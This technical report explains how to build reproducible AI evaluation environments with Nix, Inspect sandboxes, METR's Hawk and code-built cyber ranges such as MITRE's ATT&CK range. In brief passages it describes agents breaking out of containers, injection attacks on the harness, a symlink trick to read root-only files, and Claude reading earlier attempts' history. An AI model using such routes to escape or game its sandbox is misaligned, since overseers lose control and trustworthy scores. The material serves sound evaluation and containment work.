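One change in a common tool can affect thousands of packages. In June 2020, a new version of pip compiled Python files differently, and the share of Python packages in Nixpkgs that rebuilt identically fell to 6 percent. By April 2023 it was 98 percent. Nix's hashing may not fully explain such high rates, since Malka and colleagues note that Debian, a Linux distribution with a conventional package manager, consistently exceeds 95 percent.

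### Several machines in one file

*Purely Functional System Configuration Management* extends the model from packages to a complete operating system, NixOS. Configuration files and control scripts become results of a build, just like programs. van der Burg and Dolstra (2010), in *Automating System Tests Using Declarative Virtual Machines*, applied this to tests that need several machines. A test of this kind, called a NixOS test, can describe an attacker, a victim and their network in one file:

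```
pkgs.testers.runNixOSTest {
  name = "reach-victim";
  nodes.attacker = { pkgs, ... }: {
    virtualisation.vlans = [ 1 ];
    environment.systemPackages = [ pkgs.curl ];
  };
  nodes.victim = {
    virtualisation.vlans = [ 1 ];
    networking.firewall.allowedTCPPorts = [ 80 ];
    services.nginx.enable = true;
    services.nginx.virtualHosts."victim" = { };
  };
  testScript = ''
    start_all()
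    victim.wait_for_open_port(80)
    attacker.succeed("curl --fail http://victim/")
  '';
}
```

Nix builds both systems and starts them as virtual machines. According to NixOS Wiki's *NixOS VM tests*, the test driver (the program that runs the test) creates one virtual switch for each network number under `vlans` and assigns addresses from the same declarations. Both machines here are on network 1, so they can reach each other. The Python script at the end waits for the victim's web server, then has the attacker's machine request a page from it. olafklingt and Kožar say in *Integration testing with NixOS virtual machines* that such tests run on any Linux machine. According to Meinhardt's newer documentation, a test can combine virtual machines with containers.

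This suits red-team environments because a lock file can keep the victim's software at a vulnerable version that a routine update would replace. An evaluation harness could use the same driver to pass a model's commands to the attacker's machine. But Nix manages only the software and fixed configuration. If the victim's database needs customer records that change during the attack, the test script must load them for each run or the harness must restore them from a snapshot.

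### Costs, and use in AI evaluation

Nix has its own programming language, and its users often have to adapt software that expects libraries in the standard folders. Even *rix*, a tool that generates Nix recipes for users of the statistics language R, warns of Nix's "steep learning curve". Changing a basic package also means a lot of rebuilding. A new version of Glibc, for example, changes the hash of everything built on it, so somebody has to rebuild all those packages, even if most users can download the results.

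Nix builds software for Linux and macOS, so a test on a Windows desktop needs a virtual machine image from another source. Nix can check that a proprietary download matches its hash, but it can't rebuild the program without the source code, and the vendor may remove the download. Many GPU libraries, including NVIDIA's CUDA, are proprietary. They also need a suitable driver on the host machine, and a sandboxed program's store path doesn't identify that driver.

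Published examples of AI evaluators that use Nix, or the similar package manager Guix, are hard to find. Epoch AI uses Docker images for SWE-bench, and *EnvAgent* (2026) notes that benchmark developers often build Docker environments by hand and have to maintain them as dependencies change. Ron Efroni, the head of Flox, which sells a tool based on Nix, says that a few of more than a hundred companies offering sandboxes use Flox to define them, according to an article by the software company WorkOS. He has a commercial interest in the claim, and it doesn't show that anyone evaluates models in those sandboxes. *Vibenix* (2026) has AI agents write Nix recipes, but its purpose is packaging software.

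A team could adopt Nix and keep its Docker-based harness, because Nix can build images in the standard format that Docker runs. The team would then have both a digest of the finished image and a recipe that specifies its exact inputs.

### When coding agents specify the environment

A recipe depends on an accurate list of dependencies, and coding agents now write many of these lists. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist. Each agent wrote programs for 50 tasks, such as encrypting a file, in each of Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. Claude Code then repeated the whole set twice, for a total of 1,000 runs. The prompt specified a clean Ubuntu machine with only the language installed, and required a list of every package the program needed, including indirect dependencies,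 with exact versions.

The researchers ran each program in a fresh container. If it failed, they copied the error message into the conversation and let the agent try again, up to ten times. They compared the packages the agent first declared, those the package manager installed, and those the program loaded. They identified the loaded packages with a tool that recorded which files the program opened.

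Claude Code's first attempt worked for 96 percent of the JavaScript tasks but only 18 percent of the Java tasks. Codex ranged from 44 percent in C++ to 88 percent in Python and JavaScript, and Gemini from 32 percent in Python to 84 percent in JavaScript. After repairs, every agent succeeded on at least 94 percent of tasks in every language. Most repairs took one to three attempts, and nearly all the longer ones were in C++. In C++, 28 of Claude Code's 32 initial failures came from assuming that a system library such as OpenSSL was already installed. Claude Code repaired all 28 after seeing the error.

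Many of the first lists were inaccurate. The table gives averages for the three agents across their successful projects, excluding projects that neither declared nor loaded any package. It omits C++ because the tracing missed libraries that the compiler builds into the program.

| Language | Superfluous: declared but not loaded | Missing: loaded but not declared | Packages installed for each one declared |
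|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 28.7% | 2.1 |
| Java | 6.0% | 34.7% | 4.0 |
| JavaScript | 58.7% | 74.2% | 11.4 |

A missing entry often doesn't stop a program from running. If an agent lists the data-analysis library pandas but not numpy, which pandas needs, the package manager installs numpy anyway, but the agent's list doesn't specify which version. Some packages in the superfluous column may be necessary, because the researchers traced only one execution of each program, and running it with different options might load them.

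The JavaScript figures look doubtful. For Gemini, the declared and loaded packages had an average overlap score of 0.005, where 1 means identical lists, even though the programs worked. A working program would normally load at least some of the packages it declared. The score may be so low because the trace counted files in any folder called `node_modules`, including the one where npm keeps its own components.

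The comparison of repeated runs uses only the declared lists, so faults in the tracing don't affect it. Claude Code never produced the same list in all three runs of a task, in any language. It also added outside packages to about 92 percent of the tasks that the language's standard library could handle alone. A team that uses an agent to set up a benchmark should save the list and environment from the run it checked, since a second request will probably produce a different environment.

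## Inspect: creating and deleting a sandbox for every test

A Docker image or a Nix recipe specifies what a sandbox contains, but a harness has to create the sandbox, send commands into it and delete it. Inspect, which AISI released in May 2024, defines these operations as a fixed set of methods. Plugins implement these methods using containers on a laptop, containers in a data centre or full virtual machines, so a benchmark's author can keep the same tools and scorer with any of them.

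### Tools and scorers outside the sandbox

An Inspect benchmark includes tools that the model can call and a scorer that grades the result. Both are Python code that runs in the main evaluation process, even when the benchmark uses a Docker sandbox. AISI gives the example of a tool that lists the files in a directory. When the model calls it, this line sends a command to the sandbox:

```
result = await sandbox().exec(["ls", dir])
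```

Only `ls` runs in the container. The tool receives the output and returns it to the model. A scorer can use the same call to run tests on the agent's work, while the scorer's code and the correct answers stay outside the container, where the agent can't edit them.

Output still leaves the sandbox. AISI says that agents might in future use injection attacks to reach Inspect's Python code, and that it is considering defences. A more ordinary risk is that an agent could replace its report, `output.txt`, with a link to a file that only root, the administrator account, may read. A tool that reads `output.txt` as root would then give the agent the contents of that file. Inspect's file methods can apply a particular user's permissions, even when they follow links, but the tool's author has to supply the user name.

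### Commands, files and timeouts

UK AISI's *Sandboxes* lists the methods a plugin must provide. `exec()` runs a command, `write_file()` writes a file to the sandbox and `read_file()` reads one from it. An optional method, `connection()`, provides the commands a person needs to log in, which helps when a test goes wrong.

If a command fails for a documented reason, such as a missing file, the tool can pass the error to the model, which can then try something else. If an unexpected error occurs, such as a lost connection to a remote container, Inspect stops the attempt and records an error instead of a score.

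Timeouts are harder to classify. Suppose a scorer runs the agent's `solution.py` with a limit of 30 seconds and gets no result. The program may be too slow, which counts as a wrong answer in many coding benchmarks, or the container service may have stopped responding, which has nothing to do with the model. A plugin can attach one of these reasons:

- `command`: the time limit stopped the program.
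- `no_response`: the plugin gave up waiting for the sandbox, and the program may still be running.
- `unknown`: the plugin can't tell.

A scorer can then mark only the `command` cases wrong and record the others as errors. Some plugins don't record a reason for a timeout, and AISI's example scorer marks those timeouts wrong, as scorers did before this field existed. A test with the same stalled server can therefore be marked wrong with one plugin and recorded as an error with another.

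By default, `exec()` also lets a plugin repeat a timed-out command up to twice. Repeating `ls` is harmless, but a command that adds a booking to a database might add it twice, so UK AISI tells authors to switch off retries for such commands. The built-in plugins keep only the last 10 MB of each output stream and still report success, so a scorer could read half a results table without detecting that the rest is missing.

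### Setup and clean-up

Inspect uses "task" for a whole benchmark and "sample" for a single problem, which explains the names of the methods below. One evaluation goes through these steps:

1. `task_init()` downloads or builds the images, once for each distinct sandbox configuration.
2. `sample_init()` creates the sandbox for one sample.
3. Inspect copies the sample's files into the sandbox and runs its setup script, if it has one.
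4. The agent works on the problem, and the scorer grades the result.
5. `sample_cleanup()` deletes the sandbox.
6. After the last sample, `task_cleanup()` deletes anything left over, for example because the user interrupted the evaluation.

Another method, `cli_cleanup()`, lets the user delete forgotten sandboxes by hand. Every sample gets its own sandbox, even if the author specified only one configuration for the whole benchmark. This prevents the problem Anthropic found, in which Claude read the version history of earlier attempts. Inspect's `local` option doesn't offer this protection, because it runs commands in the file system of the evaluation itself. AISI recommends it only for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

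If the configuration contains a Dockerfile, Inspect first builds an image on the user's machine, with whatever package versions are current. The option `--sandbox-prebuilt` skips the build and checks that the images are already there. If one is missing, the evaluation stops before the first sample. The check looks for images by name and doesn't verify their contents.

### One environment in two formats

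The following Compose file describes an attacker's machine and a victim. The `tail` command only keeps the attacker's container running until Inspect sends it work.

```
services:
  default:
    image: attacker@sha256:<digest>
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    cpus: 1.0
    mem_limit: 512m
    networks: [range]
  victim:
    image: victim@sha256:<digest>
    cpus: 1.0
    mem_limit: 1gb
    networks: [range]
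networks:
  range:
    internal: true
```

A larger evaluation may need hundreds of these pairs at once, more than one computer can hold. Kubernetes is a system that distributes containers across a cluster, a group of connected computers. It runs them in pods, each of which holds one or more containers. AISI's Kubernetes plugin accepts Compose files and also has its own format:

```
services:
  default:
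    image: attacker@sha256:<digest>
    command: ["tail", "-f", "/dev/null"]
    resources:
      requests: {cpu: 1, memory: 512Mi}
      limits: {cpu: 1, memory: 512Mi}
  victim:
    image: victim@sha256:<digest>
    dnsRecord: true
    resources:
      requests: {cpu: 1, memory: 1Gi}
      limits: {cpu: 1, memory: 1Gi}
allowDomains:
  - pypi.org
  - files.pythonhosted.org
```

The images and services are the same, and `dnsRecord` lets the attacker find the victim by name. Kubernetes separates the memory it reserves (`requests`) from the maximum (`limits`), a distinction that can affect scores. `512m` means 512 mebibytes in the Compose file but about half a byte in Kubernetes, where "m" stands for a thousandth.

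The two files differ most in network access. The Compose file cuts both machines off from the internet because standard Compose has no setting for a list of permitted domains. It offers only no network, an internal network or the whole internet. The Kubernetes file lets the sandbox reach the two domains from which Python's installer downloads packages. Without its last three lines, it would also cut both machines off from the internet.

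### When to use a virtual machine

UK AISI published its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 with three plugins. AISI suggests Docker Compose for getting started, Kubernetes for more complex environments that must scale with demand, and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines on a team's own servers, for high-risk evaluations. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* also lists a plugin for EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, which suits a team without its own servers.

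The usual reason to choose either is to give the agent a kernel separate from the host's. An ordinary container shares its host's kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel can take over the host. In a virtual machine, the agent would control only the virtual machine's kernel and would still have to break through the software that simulates the hardware. This is a practical concern for UK AISI, which in March 2026 introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark it uses to measure whether agents can break out of containers. A test may also need a virtual machine because it involves Windows or a particular kernel version.

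Moving a test to Proxmox means specifying the machines again, because the Proxmox plugin doesn't accept Dockerfiles or Compose files. The tools and scorer can stay the same.

AISI's guidance classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. A test of chemistry knowledge may need no code execution at all.
- Host isolation keeps the agent from escaping to or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox.
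- Network isolation controls which outside systems the agent can reach.

A team can set each axis separately. An agent that summarises web pages needs internet access but perhaps no command line, while an escape test needs a command line and strong host isolation but no internet access. But the axes can interact. For example, a web search tool that runs outside the sandbox still works when the sandbox has no network. AISI leaves the choice of level to the technical lead and the senior person responsible for each evaluation, so two institutions could reasonably run the same test under different conditions.

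### Hawk: a grid of evaluations from one file

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, built a platform called Hawk for running Inspect on Amazon's cloud. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, the user lists tasks, agents and models in one YAML file (a text format for settings), and Hawk runs every combination. A file for a benchmark of short Python problems might look like this:

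```
tasks:
  - package: <benchmark repository>@<commit>
    name: inspect_evals
    items:
      - name: mbpp
agents:
  - package: <agent repository>@<commit>
    name: metr_agents
    items:
      - name: react
models:
  - package: openai
    name: openai
    items:
      - name: <model A>
      - name: <model B>
epochs: 5
token_limit: 500000
isolation: strict
```

This runs the benchmark five times with each model. Both models get the same agent program and token limit, so nobody has to copy settings between evaluations.

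For each evaluation, Hawk starts a pod called the runner, creates a fresh Python environment in it and installs the packages. The runner executes Inspect and calls the models, while the sandboxes run in separate pods. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the runner as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The runner reaches the models through a proxy with a short-lived token. The sandbox contains neither that token nor a provider's key, so an agent that searches the sandbox's whole file system finds no credentials for the model service unless the benchmark's author put some there.

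A single file doesn't necessarily pin every version. The example in METR's *Running Evaluations* gives the benchmark's repository without a commit, so the same file could install different problems or a different scorer next month. Python's installer accepts a commit after the address, as in the file above. METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* describes a stricter rule for custom runner images in Hawk, which must have a tag or digest and can't use `latest`, but other tags can also be reassigned to different images.

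Hawk has two levels of isolation. At `standard`, the benchmark's own sandbox file specifies which parts of the internet the agent can reach. At `strict`, the Hawk file specifies this instead, and if it lists no domains, the sandbox has no internet access. Strict sandboxes also get a stronger barrier between the agent and the host's kernel, either a microVM or gVisor, a program that handles most of the container's kernel requests instead of passing them to the host. As an exception, sandboxes with a GPU may use the host's kernel directly, because neither barrier can give them access to the GPU.

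### The Engineering Playbook

Hawk adds credentials, storage and access control to Inspect, and AISI had to build similar infrastructure for its own work. In June 2026 it published a guide to this infrastructure, with links to the source code where available. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides it into five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework, mainly Inspect.
- Isolate covers the sandboxes and how to match containment to the risk of a test.
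- Connect sits between researchers and model providers, and records calls and controls costs.
- Run provides the researcher's machine, data and computing power.
- Scale provides supercomputer-scale capacity for hosting the largest models whose weights are public.

The Connect and Scale layers matter for repeatability because the model runs outside the sandbox. If a score changes while the sandbox stays the same, an audit record of each call can help explain why. A team that hosts the model itself can also keep the weights fixed.

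Teams can adopt one layer without the rest. AISI, which develops Inspect, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. It also reports that Inspect's companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. These reports show that people use Inspect, but they don't establish that two laboratories get the same scores with it. UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* warns that AISI designed the Kubernetes plugin around its own infrastructure and that other clusters may need changes.

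### Resetting a sandbox instead of deleting it

Deleting every sandbox is simple but means waiting for a new one each time. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for comparing agents that can keep a pool of sandboxes and reuse each one only after resetting it. Under strict isolation, the system stops if it can't set up a sandbox or prepare the pool, so the agent never starts in an environment of unknown state. The reset must also stop any program left running by the previous attempt.

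AlphaDiana also lets researchers share sandboxes or memory between attempts on purpose. These attempts run one after another, and the system doesn't automatically retry any that update shared memory, because a failed attempt may already have changed what the next one would read. A retry in a fresh sandbox avoids this problem but can still distort a score. If an agent crashes its sandbox by using too much memory and the harness treats this as an infrastructure failure, the agent gets a second chance that an agent using less memory wouldn't need.

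In one of the experiments, the researchers tested the model Qwen on problems from AIME 26, a mathematics competition, with three different agent programs. Keeping notes from earlier attempts raised the score with OpenCode and lowered it with OpenClaw and ZeroClaw, whether the notes came from the same problem, other problems or the previous year's competition. The agents had instructions to use these notes, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a forgotten file. But it suggests that a team can't correct for leftover information by assuming that it always helps.

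For each attempt, AlphaDiana records whether the agent gave a wrong answer, the execution failed, or the score is missing. But on the two benchmarks where agents edit files or run commands, Zhou and colleagues count execution and evaluation errors as failures in the reported accuracy. Readers need the individual records to see how much of a low score came from the infrastructure.

### The same file on different clusters

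With Inspect, two laboratories can use the same tools, starting files and scorer, and the steps run in the same order on every plugin. Any difference in scores is then less likely to come from how each laboratory wrote its harness. However, the interface leaves much of the environment to the plugin, so the same Compose file can produce different networks on different plugins. The table compares Docker with Hawk's Kubernetes sandboxes at the `standard` level.

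| Network setting in the Compose file | Docker | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Services reach each other and the internet | Services reach each other but not the internet |
| `network_mode: none` | No network | No network |
| All services on one network marked `internal: true` | Services reach only each other | Services reach only each other |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Internet, through a network that other projects may share | Internet for every service except those set to `none` |

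If an author forgets the network setting, an agent can look up answers online under Docker but not on Hawk. Hawk also rejects some Compose files that it can't translate faithfully, such as one that gives one service internet access while keeping another on an internal network only. Rejecting the file at the start causes less trouble than running a test with the wrong network access.

Meridian Labs, whose founder JJ Allaire created Inspect, maintains plugins for running sandboxes on the hosted services Modal and Daytona. Its *Inspect Sandboxes* describes the usual cycle for Modal, with a fresh sandbox for each sample, but notes that a Modal-specific network setting in a Compose file overrides the ordinary one. On Daytona, it reports, commands run by default as an ordinary user who can get root access through `sudo`. An installation command that works for root in a Docker container would fail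 there until the agent added `sudo`, which takes an extra step.

Stronger isolation can also change a test. On some Hawk deployments, a strict sandbox runs in a microVM without a network card, and a proxy carries its traffic. When the sandbox has access to the whole internet, the proxy accepts each connection before it reaches the target, so a port scan (a check of which network services a machine offers) finds every port open. An agent that starts an attack with a port scan would get useless results. The network settings can also change the size of the microVM. Compared with a microVM that has a network card, one with no network access can have up to 128 MiB less memory and one fewer processor, and one that reaches a list of named domains through the proxy can have up to 128 MiB more memory and one more processor.

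The file alone may not show which kernel barrier is in use. At the `standard` level, Hawk uses gVisor if the benchmark does not define the main service. If the benchmark defines that service without naming a barrier, the service's container shares the host's kernel, unless the cluster's operator has chosen another default. METR tells users to check the final settings that Kubernetes receives. Teams that want to compare scores across clusters should store those settings with the results, along with the versions of Inspect and the plugin.

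## Cyber ranges built from code

The Inspect file with one attacker and one victim describes about the smallest possible attack test. A real company's network has dozens of machines, most of them useless for the attack, and firewalls that limit which machines can reach each other. Testers imitate this with a cyber range, a network of simulated machines for practising or testing attacks and defence. Because its machines depend on one another, a range takes hours to build and can break in more ways than a coding sandbox.

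### Why one victim is not enough

AISI's early automated cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a vulnerable server and finds a hidden string, the flag. These are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two strings. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute began to build ranges instead. Most challenges use only Linux and at most a handful of containers on a flat network, where every container can reach every other, so a quick scan shows the agent everything. There are also few false leads and usually no monitoring that might catch the attack.

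An office network also has Windows desktops, mail and file servers, and a directory service such as Microsoft's Active Directory, which stores each employee's account and controls what they can access. An intruder has to explore the network, abandon dead ends and avoid the monitoring. Ghanem says much of this work is too boring for a competition, but he counts it among the bottlenecks most worth measuring when comparing people with models. The parts of a range also have to fit together. For example, a document on one machine might describe another part of the network. Ghanem says tools that generate ranges by combining weaknesses from a list rarely produce such links.

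AISI considered adding firewalls to its Kubernetes clusters but expected continued trouble with Windows and with realistic monitoring. It chose instead to run all of a range's machines inside a hypervisor, the software that hosts virtual machines, on large physical servers. This gives AISI control over the network and a fairly safe place to run unpatched software. The Proxmox plugin lets Inspect use such virtual machines.

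*Introducing GhostWorks* (2026), by the security company SpecterOps, reports that the company helped build The Last Ones, one of the institute's ranges. The range simulates a corporate network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI scores agents by the number of steps they complete, so an agent that gets halfway scores higher than one that never leaves the first machine.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys. The best system tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the Codex agent, succeeded on 31.7 percent of the tasks in these ranges. Agents failed partly because they spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. The decoys are therefore part of the test, and a team that left them out to save memory would be running an easier test under the same name.

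Some ranges also have defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers achieved 41 to 100 percent success in ranges without a defender. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 defended a military scenario with 15 machines, the attacker compromised none of them, and in an office scenario the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends active defenders. However, a defender that is itself a language model varies between runs, so the range may react differently even when the starting files are identical. Testers need to record the defender's model and instructions as well as the attacker's, and probably need more runs.

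### A small range on paper

Building even a small Windows network by hand is slow. In SpecterOps (2024), an employee describes building a lab for SCCM, Microsoft's software for managing a company's computers. The work took hours of creating virtual machines and configuring the domain (the machines and accounts under one directory), plus several long calls with a colleague to find out why the prerequisites kept failing.

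Teams often divide the automated version of this work among three programs: Packer makes machine images, Terraform creates machines and networks, and Ansible configures the running machines. Take a range on Amazon's cloud with an attacker's machine and an office file server, where the planted weakness is a payroll folder that every account can read. This Packer file makes the server's image:

```
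source "amazon-ebs" "fileserver" {
  region        = "eu-west-2"
  source_ami    = "<image ID>"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
  ssh_username  = "ubuntu"
  ami_name      = "range-fileserver-1"
}
build {
  sources = ["source.amazon-ebs.fileserver"]
  provisioner "shell" {
    inline = [
      "sudo apt-get update",
      "sudo apt-get install -y samba=<version>"
    ]
  }
}
```

Packer starts a temporary machine from the source image, installs the file-sharing program Samba, saves the disk as a new image and deletes the machine. kostaskoutrou, who is building a home range with these tools, points out that machines created from this image start with their packages already installed. As with a Dockerfile, the team should keep the finished image as well as the Packer file, because the file pins Samba but not the libraries that Samba needs.

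Terraform creates the network and the server:

```
resource "aws_vpc" "range" {
  cidr_block = "10.0.0.0/16"
}
resource "aws_subnet" "office" {
  vpc_id     = aws_vpc.range.id
  cidr_block = "10.0.2.0/24"
}
resource "aws_instance" "fileserver" {
  ami           = "<image ID from Packer>"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
  subnet_id     = aws_subnet.office.id
  private_ip    = "10.0.2.10"
}
```

The server's block refers to the office subnet, and the subnet's block refers to the network, so Terraform creates the network first, then the subnet, then the server, whatever their order in the file. The attacker's machine needs two more blocks of the same form, and firewall rules need a few others. The file declares no internet gateway, so the machines have no route to the internet. This is another reason to install Samba with Packer, before the server joins the closed network.

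Ansible then connects to the running server and configures it:

```
- hosts: fileserver
  become: true
  tasks:
    - name: Alice has an account
      ansible.builtin.user:
        name: alice
    - name: Every account can read the payroll folder
      ansible.builtin.file:
        path: /srv/payroll
        state: directory
        owner: alice
        mode: "0755"
    - name: The file server is running
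      ansible.builtin.service:
        name: smbd
        state: started
```

The planted weakness is the value `0755`, which lets every account on the server read the folder.

Some of these files need changes before they work on another host. *Reproducible and Portable Workflows for Scientific Computing and HPC in the Cloud* (2020) found that the same Ansible file worked with different cloud providers, but the Terraform file had to be changed for each. The files also usually depend on infrastructure that someone has to set up first. *CTF as a Service* (2026) describes a training platform that a few scripts can rebuild with Terraform and Ansible, but the scripts need a Proxmox server that is already configured.

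### Plan, apply and the state file

`terraform plan` computes the changes needed to make the infrastructure match the files, and `terraform apply` makes them. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (2020) explains that Terraform compares the running infrastructure with the script and submits only the necessary changes.

To make this comparison, Terraform needs a record of which machines in an Amazon account belong to the range. It keeps this record in a state file, which links each block, such as `aws_instance.fileserver`, to the identifier Amazon gave the machine. freeCodeCamp's *How Enterprise Teams Manage Infrastructure at Scale with Terraform* notes that creating a resource and recording it are separate steps. If the connection fails between them, the machine exists but the state file doesn't list it, and the next apply may try to create it again. Two engineers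 applying changes at the same time can cause similar trouble, so teams usually share one state file and lock it during an apply. The file can also contain passwords in plain text, so it's best to keep it away from any machine the agent can reach.

After a successful apply, a second one should change nothing. If $A$ is the operation that brings a range from state $x$ to the specified state, then

$$A(A(x)) = A(x).$$

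Engineers call this property idempotence. If an apply stops halfway, the engineer can safely run it again, and Terraform creates only what is missing. Ansible's standard tasks are idempotent too, so a second run leaves Alice's existing account unchanged. But Ansible also accepts arbitrary shell commands, and a command that appends a line to a settings file will append it again on every run.

An idempotent tool can also detect drift. If nobody has edited the files since the last apply but the plan still shows a change, something in the infrastructure has changed.

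| What happened since the last apply | What the plan proposes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No changes |
| An engineer gave the file server more memory through Amazon's website | Going back to the original machine size |
| Somebody deleted the file server | Creating one machine |
| Somebody added an extra machine by hand | No changes, because the machine is not in the state file |
| The agent changed Alice's password | No changes, because Terraform does not look inside machines |

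The last row matters most for evaluation, because Terraform may report no changes even after an attacker has stolen passwords and altered files. A clean plan therefore doesn't show that a range is ready for the next agent. Ansible checks settings inside the machines, but only those its tasks mention. Running both tools again would restore the payroll folder's permissions but leave any program the agent had installed.

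### The range for MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also runs evaluations in which its staff imitate known attackers to test commercial security products, not AI models. It released the latest results in December 2025 (MITRE, 2025) and has also published the code for the range, which is a rare public example of this size.

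The range imitates an organisation with offices and cloud services. MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* lists 26 victim machines in two separate domains, Detections and Protections.

| Operating system | Detections | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2022 | 5: directory, mail, remote desktop, two file servers | 5: the same roles |
| Windows 11 | 4 desktops | 4 desktops |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | 5: remote access, sign-on, task board, source code, data transfer | 3: remote access, sign-on, device management |
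| Total | 14 | 12 |

Another 16 machines support the test. They include the attackers' computers, a name server, servers that redirect the attackers' traffic, and a mirror of the Windows package collection Chocolatey, so that the Windows machines can get packages from inside the range.

MITRE's *Infrastructure as Code (Terraform)* (2025) divides the deployment into three stages, each with its own state file:

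1. `orgs` creates the Amazon accounts for the two domains.
2. `s3` uploads the organisation's data and the files that the attackers will need.
3. `range` creates the machines and the networks between them.

The order matters because the later stages use account details from `orgs`. In each stage, the engineer saves the plan to a file and applies that file, so Terraform carries out the plan the engineer read and not a new one. Afterwards, the engineer connects to the range through a VPN and starts Ansible.

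According to MITRE's *Getting Started*, one apply takes 20 to 40 minutes, and the whole Terraform deployment takes 40 minutes to 2 hours. Ansible takes another 1 to 3 hours. A complete build therefore takes 1 hour 40 minutes to 5 hours if nothing fails. The guide warns that the engineer's computer must not go to sleep or lose its VPN connection while Ansible is running.

These times leave out some work that the code can't do. Amazon offers no ready-made Windows 11 image and MITRE can't share the one it used, so the published files put Windows Server 2022 on all eight desktops. MITRE doesn't guarantee that the attacks will work there as intended. It strongly recommends using a real Windows 11 image, which a team can build with Packer after checking Microsoft's and Amazon's licence terms. Two teams could therefore deploy the same version of the code and get different desktops. Amazon may also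 stop the deployment until somebody accepts an image's terms on its website. According to MITRE's index of infrastructure pages, some manual steps remain after Ansible has finished.

### Why evaluators copy a prepared range

Every attempt needs an undamaged range, because an agent's attack damages the range in ways that can help the next agent. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against the same target.

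UK AISI reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Ten attempts per model leave much uncertainty about the difference. If both models were equally likely to complete the range, nine successes across the twenty attempts would be split at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time.

Suppose a team wanted ten attempts on a range that took as long to build as MITRE's. Building it from scratch every time, one after another, would take between 16 hours 40 minutes and 50 hours, before any agent had started. The alternative is to build the range once, check it, save all its machines, and start each attempt from a copy. For $n$ attempts, a build time $B$ and a copying time $c$, the total is

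$$B + nc \quad \text{instead of} \quad nB.$$

If a copy took ten minutes, ten attempts would need between 3 hours 20 minutes and 6 hours 40 minutes of preparation.

The team could also build ten ranges at the same time. This would be affordable, since MITRE estimates that its range costs about $2,500 a month, or roughly $3.40 an hour. But separate builds can differ. MITRE's *Configuration Overview*, which covers an earlier round, lists an Ansible file that downloads "the most up-to-date artifacts" to the attackers' machines, so a range built after an update would have different tools from one built before it. Copies of one prepared range all have the same tools and any build mistakes, so the comparison between agents stays fair.

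Copies of a range also have the same machine names and addresses, so each copy needs its own network. Otherwise, two file servers will both use 10.0.2.10, and one agent's attack may reach the other agent's range. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ranges that customers can run in many copies at once.

The team still needs the code to make a corrected version, just as it needs the Dockerfile behind a stored image. Occasionally rebuilding from scratch also shows whether the code still works, which restoring saved disks does not.

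### What the files capture badly

Some parts of a range depend on the date. An encryption certificate is valid only between two dates, so a website in a saved range may stop working a year later even though none of its files have changed. Trial versions of Windows also expire, as do passwords in many organisations. MITRE's earlier round included Ansible files for repairing expired logins on Windows servers and desktops, which suggests its engineers ran into this problem.

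Setting the clocks back to the day of the save can prevent expiry, but all the machines' clocks must match. By default, Active Directory refuses logins from a machine whose clock is more than five minutes off. Outside services may also reject a machine whose clock is set to last year, so it is easier to keep the clocks set back in a closed range than in one that connects to real services.

A Windows computer has its own password for the directory and changes it every 30 days by default. If a team restores an old copy of a desktop without restoring the directory server, the passwords on the two machines may no longer match, which breaks the trust between them. MITRE's files include a repair for this. Teams can avoid the mismatch by saving all the machines in the range at the same moment and restoring them together.

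Random identifiers can break grading scripts when a range is rebuilt. Each new Active Directory domain gets a random security identifier, which forms part of the identifier of every account in the domain. A script that hard-codes an identifier from one build will fail on the next, even if both builds came from the same files. The script should look up the identifier in the running range instead.

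Other random values should differ between attempts. For some tests of web applications, Liu and colleagues put a random string in the database and check whether the agent's submission can retrieve it. If the string were fixed, it could end up in a published solution, and a later model could then produce it without attacking anything. A team that starts every attempt from a copy needs to replace such strings after copying and record the new ones for the grader.

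People also leave documents, browser histories and half-finished messages on their computers, which a fresh installation lacks. MITRE's files fill user profiles and add decoy documents. Someone still has to write this material, and an agent may notice if every employee has the same files.

### Checks before the first attempt

A range can build without errors and still not work. For example, Ansible can report that the mail server is running when nobody can log in to it. Before an attempt starts, a checking program should use each service as an employee would, by logging in, opening a shared file or sending a message. MITRE's range has a machine in each of its two domains solely for checking the victims. Both machines are in the desktop subnets, so their traffic passes through the same firewalls as an office computer's. The evaluation program by Liu and colleagues also monitors whether the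 targets are ready and records how each run ended, so that researchers can tell an agent's failure from an infrastructure fault.

The team must also show that the intended route works from start to finish. SpecterOps says its scenarios have known completion paths. A script can follow such a path without a model, much as SWE-bench's maintainers tested their images by applying the developers' fixes. On a range with 32 dependent steps, a broken service at step 7 would stop every model after step 6, and the results would look like a shared limit in ability. The script changes the range, so the team should run it on a copy and delete the copy afterward.

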